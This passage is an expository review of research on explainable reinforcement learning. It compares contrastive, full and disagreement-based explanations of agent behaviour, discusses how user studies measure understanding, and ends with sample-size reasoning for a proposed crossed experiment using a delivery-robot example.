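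Participants who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than those who received full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). These are the median ratings on a five-point scale:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

(Another passage in the paper gives the two figures for full explanations the other way round, but they are the lowest in either case.)

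The group with contrastive explanations also felt that they understood the system better, but only in one of the six situations (p = 0.041). This is weak evidence, because six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one result below 0.05 by luck. In two situations, the group was more confident that the system had acted correctly (p = 0.005 and 0.040). The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations or their level of detail.

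Neither type of explanation significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. In two situations, the pancake flip and the charging drone, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). The paper concludes that poor or overlong explanations may reduce trust. In the same two situations, participants who saw both explanations preferred the full one, so people can prefer an explanation that makes them less confident in the system.

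Length may not be the only reason for the doubt. Two of the drone's full explanations mention a task to guide a rescue worker, although its task at the time was to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions omit this, so some of the extra trust may have come from leaving out a mistake. The study also didn't test whether participants could predict what either system would do, so it doesn't contradict the maze study. Contrastive explanations could increase trust without making an agent's behaviour easier to work out.

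Even when a contrastive explanation is shorter than a full one, it takes more effort for the reader than no explanation. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) tested contrastive explanations on people supervising a collision-avoidance system for ships. Participants found them useful, especially for comparing the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, but also reported a higher workload.

### Showing where two agents disagree

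When a person has to choose between two agents, such as two models of delivery robot, the comparison is part of the task, so nobody has to guess a foil. The robots may behave identically on most routes, so watching each at length would be a slow way to find out how they differ.

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, present a program called DISAGREEMENTS that finds the differences automatically. It works as follows:

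1. One agent leads, and at each step the program checks what the other agent would do in the same state.
2. When their choices differ, the program lets the second agent follow its own policy for several steps and records where it ends up.
3. It then returns the second agent to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader.
4. After a number of runs, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

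This produces far too many disagreements to show, so the program ranks them. Agents may measure value on different scales, so it first converts each agent's Q-values to a range from 0 to 1:

Q′ = (Q − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q)

The value V of a state is the sum of both agents' converted values for it. The importance of a disagreement is the difference between the states in which the two agents end up:

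importance = |V(last state of the leader) − V(last state of the other agent)|

COViz later used a similar rule for two actions of a single agent, also because a disagreement matters little if both paths soon lead to the same state.

Amitai and Amir compared their program with HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that makes a separate video of each agent. HIGHLIGHTS selects moments when the agent's best action is worth much more than its second-best. Two good agents may well agree at these moments, and their videos then look alike even if they behave differently elsewhere.

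The main study used Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The best of three agents scored about 110,000 points on average, and the others about 55,000 and 50,000. Seventy-four people watched videos of each pair of agents and chose the better player. For all three pairs, those who saw disagreements chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, including for the two agents with similar scores (p = 0.018). Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group rejected the best agent because it seemed indecisive, which the researchers traced to a single clip of the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

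A second study, with 45 people, tested whether the videos conveyed differences in how agents drive on a motorway. The results were mixed, with no clear advantage over HIGHLIGHTS. A video of a few disagreements may be enough for finding the better agent but not for describing how two agents differ.

The two methods in the Frogger study also differed in both how they chose scenes and how they displayed them. DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents on the same screen, starting from the same situation, while HIGHLIGHTS showed them in separate videos. People might have done just as well watching both agents side by side in randomly chosen scenes.

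### Judging whether an update helped

*Assessing Policy Updates* separates these two effects. Participants watched an agent in a small grid, where it earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants could correct any action they disagreed with, and the program then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched their corrections. They did this five times, and most of them could accept or reject each new policy.

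This is a realistic problem because feedback doesn't always improve an agent. In the control group, which received every update automatically, the new policy was better only 65% of the time when averaged over 18 test layouts.

The researchers recruited 308 people and kept 280. After each update, the 69 people in the control group received only a notice. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side. One group of 62 saw them on the layout on which they had given feedback, and another of 76 saw them on a random layout. The remaining 73 people saw them on the layout where the two policies' scores differed most, which the paper calls a salient contrast.

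People who saw the salient contrast were best at choosing the policy that performed better across all the layouts. They did significantly better than those who saw the same layout (p = 0.003) or a random one (p < 0.0001). The random group also saw both policies side by side, so the choice of scene must also matter.

The salient contrast helped most when an update had made the agent worse. People who saw it chose correctly on 73% of these updates, compared with 42% for people who saw the original layout (p = 0.0002). People who saw the original layout were better at judging performance on that layout. When an update had improved the agent there, 90% of them recognised the improvement, compared with 78% of people who saw the salient contrast (p = 0.004).

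These choices also affected which agent people ended up with. The final agents averaged 9.77 in the salient-contrast group, 9.02 in the random group and 8.11 in the control group. The salient-contrast group was also the only one in which people who let the agent play for a cash bonus had significantly better agents than people who chose to play themselves. As with other explanations, satisfaction was a poor guide, since it didn't differ significantly between the three groups that saw demonstrations.

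The experiment's way of choosing the most revealing layout would be hard to reproduce in practice, because the program relied on the same points system that determined which policy was better. People often train agents through feedback because they can't write down exactly what they want. Without a points system, the program would have to find revealing scenes in some other way.

The most striking difference can also be misleading. Suppose a new policy scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 of 18 layouts and 5 points less on the other. The new policy is better by 0.67 points on average, but the demonstration would show only the layout where it does worse, so a viewer would probably reject a good update. Adding a typical layout, or stating how often each policy does better, would reduce this risk.

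### Different priorities or different abilities

When two agents have different priorities, there is no single answer to which is better. One delivery robot might take the short corridor because its designers prioritised speed, while another takes it because it never learned that the floor is slippery. A manager could reasonably choose the first robot, but the second needs more training. A video of either robot choosing a different route from a more cautious robot would look the same.

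Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to tell these cases apart. They count a disagreement as a difference in preference only if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents strongly favour their own action. The program converts each agent's Q-values into shares that add up to 1, takes the largest share for each agent, and requires the average of the two to exceed 0.8.
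- The agents place a similar value on the situation in which they disagree. After the program converts their values to a scale from 0 to 1, the difference must be less than 0.1.
- After each agent has followed its own policy for up to ten steps, they are about equally satisfied with where they have ended up, again to within 0.1.

If one agent ends up much less satisfied than the other, the disagreement probably reflects a lack of ability.

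The researchers tested this on simulated cars merging into a lane that contained another car. A cautious agent slowed down and merged behind the other car. The researchers compared this agent with agents that received a larger reward for making progress, and recorded the disagreements over 1,000 runs.

| Weight on progress | All disagreements with the cautious agent | Disagreements in preference |
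|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The agent with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other car, while the rest sped up and merged in front, so the program correctly identified which agents had a different strategy. It found no differences in preference between agents trained in the same way, or between a fully trained agent and one with a tenth of the training. The agents in these pairs still chose different actions about 1,800 to 3,000 times, so treating every different action as a difference in strategy would be misleading.

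Because the method relies on the agents' own values, it could misclassify ignorance as a preference when an agent is confident. A robot that has never learned about the slippery floor might still strongly favour its choice and assign a high value to the result. The experiment's results with barely trained agents don't rule this out, because a well-trained agent with one gap in its knowledge could look quite different.

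The explanations also need work. In one example, the program reports that the cautious agent prefers states in which the car's position (x and y), heading (h) and speed (v) are smaller and its steering angle (u) is larger. Someone choosing a car would rather hear that one agent merges behind other cars and the other in front of them. Gajcin and colleagues did not run a user study, so it is unclear whether people could work this out from the program's answer.

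### Making the differences fewer

An agent's designer can also choose a policy that is easy to explain by contrast. Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, start from a policy that the user already follows and look for the best improvement that changes only a few decisions. In symbols, the program solves this problem:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected number of changed actions ≤ κ

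A lower κ gives a shorter explanation but may mean less reward. The explanation lists the changes in order and describes their combined effect, for example that going north instead of east in one region, and then east instead of south in the next, will collect more reward. If the data are too sparse to show whether a result the user cares about will improve or worsen, the explanation reports the difference as unknown.

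In a simple navigation task, the policy with the highest reward required three changes and spent less time in an area where the user wanted to stay. Allowing only two changes gave a policy with a lower reward that stayed in that area longer, which some users might prefer. Yao and colleagues tested the idea only on this task and a small artificial problem, and did not involve users. For the delivery robot, such a limit could stop an update from changing dozens of routes to save a few seconds on each, so workers would have fewer changes to learn.

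### When each form is the better choice

A complete description is the safer choice for a policy that fits on a page. In the maze study, a contrastive tree half the size of the complete one only did as well. If people have just learned the policy used for comparison, a contrastive explanation therefore probably has to be less than half as long as the complete one to be more helpful. A smaller reduction may be enough if they have known that policy for years, but none of these experiments tested this.

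Suppose the delivery building has 40 regular journeys and the new robot takes a different route on two of them. Workers who know the old robot need to hear only about those two. If 25 journeys have changed, a list of the changes is still shorter than a complete guide, but the guide would be easier to use because workers with only the list would have to remember which 15 journeys are missing from it and what the old robot did on each. Someone who started last week doesn't know the old robot, so they need the complete guide in both cases.

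A designer can also keep the contrast while reducing the memory load, by marking the two new routes in a complete guide and printing the old ones beside them. The guide would be slightly longer, but readers wouldn't have to remember the old robot's policy. The maze study didn't test this format, and Narayanan and colleagues leave open whether a better presentation would make contrastive explanations more effective.

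The person's task matters as much as the explanation's length. To predict what an agent will do in any situation, people need information about all of its behaviour, whether from the explanation or memory. To choose between two agents or judge an update, they need the differences, preferably with some indication of how typical they are. Someone puzzled by a single decision needs an answer that addresses their foil. If the explainer had to guess the foil, it should also give the remaining reasons, since a wrong guess can leave out the reason the person wanted, as happened in the pancake example.

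A safety inspector should not rely on differences alone. If both the old robot and the new one park in front of a fire exit, a list of what has changed won't include this behaviour.

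## Testing whether the person understands the agent better

A safety inspector, a new worker and a manager choosing between two robots need explanations for different purposes, so no single test can show whether an explanation works. Researchers either test whether people can use what they learned, for example to predict the agent's next action, or ask them to rate the explanation. These two measures often give conflicting results, and most papers in the field report neither.

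In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that an explanation should be actionable, meaning that it can change what people do. They call measures of behaviour objective and ratings subjective. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tools for comparing explanation methods, instead reserves "objective" for measures that involve no people, such as how closely an explanation matches the agent's policy. Such measures don't test whether the worker understands the explanation.

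### What each test can show

| Test | Question for a worker | What a correct answer doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Next action (task prediction) | Which way will the robot turn here? | Whether the worker knows what the robot is trying to achieve |
| Goal or priorities | Does the robot care more about time or about slipping? | Whether the worker can predict a particular route |
| Better agent | Which of these two robots performs better? | Whether the worker knows why |
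| Own wishes | Is this the best route, given what delays and slips cost you? | Whether the worker can predict other routes |
| Cause of a failure | What made the robot take the wrong turning? | Whether the worker understands its normal behaviour |
| Decision without help | Which route would you choose here? | Whether the worker understands this robot |

Task prediction is the most common test because it is easy to score. But people can sometimes guess the next action without understanding the agent, and an agent may take thousands of actions to reach one goal. Gyevnar and Towers therefore also suggest asking about sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge. Researchers have no agreed way to determine a trained agent's true sub-goal, so they would have to label the right answers by hand.

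To test whether people understand an agent's overall goal, researchers can train several agents with different rewards in the same game, so that they know the right answer in advance. Participants in the COViz studies saw agents trained this way and judged which of two rewards was larger. Asking people to pick the better agent is closer to what a buyer has to do, but someone could pass the Frogger test just by noticing which agent's frog gets run over.

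The test of a person's own wishes is the only one whose right answer depends on the person. Sukkerd and colleagues used it for robot routes by giving participants a list of costs. It can reveal that a robot works as designed but that the design doesn't match its owner's priorities.

A developer is more likely to need to know the cause of a failure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* tested whether people could identify which features of the agent's surroundings had led to an unwanted action, with 37 people given explanations and another 33 given none.

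Having people make decisions without help measures what they have learned, as in the experiment with predicted foils for exercises. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) also tests people without help, but measures their understanding of a prediction model. After participants had explored the model with an assistant, the researchers removed the assistant and asked two sets of eight questions, one about how the model works and one about recognising its errors.

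Any of these tests can fail if the explanation gives away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers point out that task prediction can't be used for an explanation that names the next action. A worker who has just read that the robot would take the short corridor if it slipped on fewer than 15% of trips can repeat this without understanding it. It would be better to ask what the robot would do if the penalty for a slip fell from 20 to 10, because the worker can't work that out from the 15% threshold alone.

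When people and agents work together, researchers can also measure how well the team performs and how often its members get in each other's way. A team may do well without any explanation, so researchers need to compare these scores with those of teams that received none. Response times are easy to record but very noisy.

### Why ratings and test scores disagree

Ratings are useful because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. But ratings can lead researchers to choose the wrong design, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their simulated AI judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage and explained its answer with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

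In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This was a proxy task, an artificial substitute for what people would really use the AI to do. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and made their own decision about the meal. Everyone saw both types of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI: pictures | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Judging the meal: pictures | Judging the meal: ingredients |
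|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who judged the meals themselves trusted the ingredient lists more, but the pictures helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01). Results from the proxy task would not have predicted either finding. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

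Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People can't predict an AI's answer without studying the explanation, but they can judge a meal by accepting the recommendation. The ingredient lists took more thought, so people may have skipped them and relied on the AI. They may also have taken the extra complexity as a sign of competence. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the pictures, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

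This account is plausible, but the reversal may not be entirely due to effort, because the two main experiments differed in other ways. People predicting the AI also saw the meal's true fat content, and the explanations were worded slightly differently.

Explanations improved people's decisions overall. Participants got 74% right with them, 68% with only a recommendation and 46% with no AI. However, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.

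Whether task prediction is a proxy depends on the person's job. A worker who shares a corridor with a delivery robot needs to predict where it will go, but for a manager who has to decide when to overrule the robot, the same test is a proxy.

Ratings can also rise because an explanation is persuasive. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when a misleading explanation hid the bias. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* advises caution about its participants' favourable opinions because enthusiasm may wear off. People who have misunderstood an explanation usually don't know it, so they may sincerely report that it was clear.

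### Can people tell what a Pac-Man agent wants?

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, confidence and accuracy for four explanation methods. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They included the last goal to test whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense for a human player.

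The 100 online participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four options. They answered four questions for each method and rated their confidence each time. Guessing would give a score of 25%.

| What the explanation showed | Correct | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent's decisions from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
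| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| A sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

("Confidently" combines the answers "confident" and "very confident".)

Only the video helped participants do clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The forecast of rewards came second, mainly because participants recognised the agent that tried to lose a life about half the time. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so they could identify it from the minus signs. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

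Participants' confidence matched their accuracy only for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Only five answers were "very unconfident". When participants saw only the next action, 21% of their "very confident" answers were right. They also rated their understanding of this explanation almost as highly as that of the video, although they got far fewer answers right. The forecast of rewards had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy.

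The video may have done well because people could watch the agent chase ghosts or avoid them. No group saw an ordinary video of the agent playing, so we can't tell from the study whether choosing a similar moment from training made a difference. The study does have something close to a control condition, since Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can serve as a "no explanation" baseline. The saliency maps didn't help people more than that baseline did.

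Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and that the agents were sometimes bad at pursuing their own goals. None of the four explanations compared the agent's action with a foil or took the participant's beliefs into account. Researchers could use the same test to find out whether doing so would help.

### Testing "when", "why not" and "what" separately

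A person may be able to predict what a robot will do next without knowing why it skipped a task. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) therefore scored three types of question separately in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their program explains teams of agents, such as robots that rescue people and fight fires, in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings.

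The order of some tasks in these teams is uncertain. The program uses "must" for conditions that are always necessary and "may" for those that might not be. For example, it might report that task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may need to be complete too.

The 21 participants used both these explanations and a baseline that combined separate explanations of each agent. With each method, they answered two questions of each type:

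- For "when", they read the conditions for a task beside a map of the robots and made a prediction.
- For "why not", they read why a task had failed on one map and applied this to a second map.
- For "what", they used an explanation of which tasks could follow.

The new explanations led to significantly more correct answers for all three types, with effect sizes of 2.16, 2.96 and 2.69. These are very large, but they appear to be relative to how much people's improvements varied, not how much their scores varied, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.35 standard deviations in the exercise study. The baseline also left out all the "may" conditions, so people who read it lacked information they needed for some predictions.

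The study is good evidence that explanations should tell people about uncertainty. It doesn't test whether contrast helps, because both methods answered the same "why not" questions and there was no condition without explanations.

Participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust. But in a companion study of 20 people, which tested summaries of the whole team's behaviour, only the rating for completeness improved significantly, even though the average score rose from 3.1 to 4.25 correct answers out of 6 and participants knew their scores when they gave their ratings.

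### How many papers include a user study

Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and others in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (22%) included user studies. Saulières more recently counted 55 of 238 (23%) for papers up to 2024. An earlier review, also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found 12 of 49 (24%). The surveys cover some of the same papers, but their figures show no sign that the share with user studies is growing. Saulières's figure calls for some caution because he also gives 55 as the number of papers that compare their method with others.

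The proportion is much lower in explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The difference may be partly due to how the surveys selected papers. Some of the evaluations were very weak, such as asking people whether they thought something was explainable, or comparing an explanation with one that contained obvious logical flaws.

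### Common faults in the studies

Many studies, including the StarCraft II study, can't show whether contrast helps because they don't compare contrastive explanations with matching ones that have no foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* describes a rare exception, a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and others. In that study, contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why?", but they helped people decide who was responsible for a collision or near miss.

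Researchers often test explanations on students or online workers instead of the intended users. This matters less when the task needs no special knowledge, or when participants have the right experience. Zhang and colleagues recruited their eight players through a mailing list for graduate students, but the players had spent an average of more than 1,000 hours on strategy games. But an online worker who learned about a delivery building only minutes earlier has none of the habits and expectations that a human-centred explanation is supposed to address.

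Exclusions can bias a comparison if they depend on what happened after researchers assigned people to groups. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* kept only people who had used the explanation interface at least once and made at least two attempts at a plan, including one that could work. If one interface was easier to use, less able participants might have remained in that group but been excluded from the other. The study of belief-desire-intention agents removed 27 people because two measures of their trust disagreed, even though trust was one of the outcomes. Reporting results for everyone assigned to each group would show whether such exclusions changed the results.

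Another problem is testing only states that the researchers selected. *xSRL* (2024), which explains whether agents behave safely, used the states where the agent's estimated risk was highest. These make sense for a safety inspection, but the results may not apply to routine decisions. A fair test would include some states chosen at random.

Most studies also use small grids or simple games. Gyevnar and Towers accept these as a first step but want researchers to move on to tasks closer to real-world use. Small tasks may put contrastive explanations at a disadvantage, as in the maze study.

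### A study that separates contrast from fit

The case for human-centred contrastive explanations is that a contrast helps and that fitting the explanation to the receiver also helps. To test these claims separately, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups, who would get explanations with or without a contrast and with or without fitting. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used this kind of crossed design to study how people teach a coffee-carrying robot, combining the presence or absence of explanations with two ways of choosing the robot's questions.

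Participants would first predict the delivery robot's routes and estimate how often it slips and how large the penalty is. A program would use each person's answers to write an explanation for them. Participants in the groups without fitting would receive an explanation written for somebody else. The explanations would then have the same overall content and length with and without fitting, and only the match to the person would differ.

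Worker A underestimates how often the robot slips, and worker B underestimates the penalty. Worker A could receive any of these four explanations:

| | Written for worker B | Written for worker A |
|---|---|---|
| Without a contrast | "I took the long corridor. The penalty for a slip is 20." | "I took the long corridor. I slip on one trip in five on polished floors." |
| With a contrast | "I took the long corridor rather than the short one because the penalty for a slip is 20." | "I took the long corridor rather than the short one because I slip on one trip in five on polished floors." |

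In a larger building, people without a fitted explanation would often also get a foil they hadn't considered. A study can't separate the two factors perfectly, because worker A may think of the short corridor as soon as the robot mentions polished floors. Asking participants afterwards which route they had compared with the robot's would show how often this happened.

In the main test, participants would predict the robot's route in new buildings after the explanation has been taken away. Some of these buildings should be chosen at random. Participants could also decide when to overrule a robot that sometimes makes mistakes, which would show whether an explanation had made them trust it too much. A fifth group would get no explanation, to test whether any version helps.

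If contrast helped equally whether or not the explanation was fitted to the person, designers could use the agent's second-best action as the foil without modelling the person. If only fitting helped, they could correct the person's beliefs without naming a foil. If contrast helped only when the explanation was fitted (an interaction between the two factors), they would need both contrast and fitting.

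Interactions require many participants. For a simple comparison of two groups, the usual approximation is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If d is 0.4, each group needs about 98 people. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so the uncertainty in four averages adds up and the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.4 takes about 196 people in each of the four groups, or 784 in total. If researchers had to exclude as many people as in the maze study, they would need to recruit about 1,340.

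Even this might not be enough. The exercise experiment tested three of the four combinations, all but explanations fitted to people without naming a foil. Predicted foils improved learning by 0.35 standard deviations over one-sided explanations and by 0.26 over random foils, so random foils improved it by about 0.09 over one-sided explanations. If fitting explanations to people had no effect without a foil, the interaction would be 0.35 − 0.09 = 0.26 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 464 people per group.

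An experiment with groups of 30, like those in the StarCraft II study, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. It would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.4. A measured difference also has to exceed about 0.52 to be statistically significant, so any significant result would exaggerate a true difference of 0.4.

Having every participant try all four versions would make the study much smaller. If participants' scores in different conditions correlate at 0.5, about 98 people in total could be enough to detect an interaction of 0.4. But participants would remember what the first explanation taught them, so each version would need a different robot, and the order would have to vary between participants. This design would be more practical for testing real delivery workers, since few companies could provide 784 of them.
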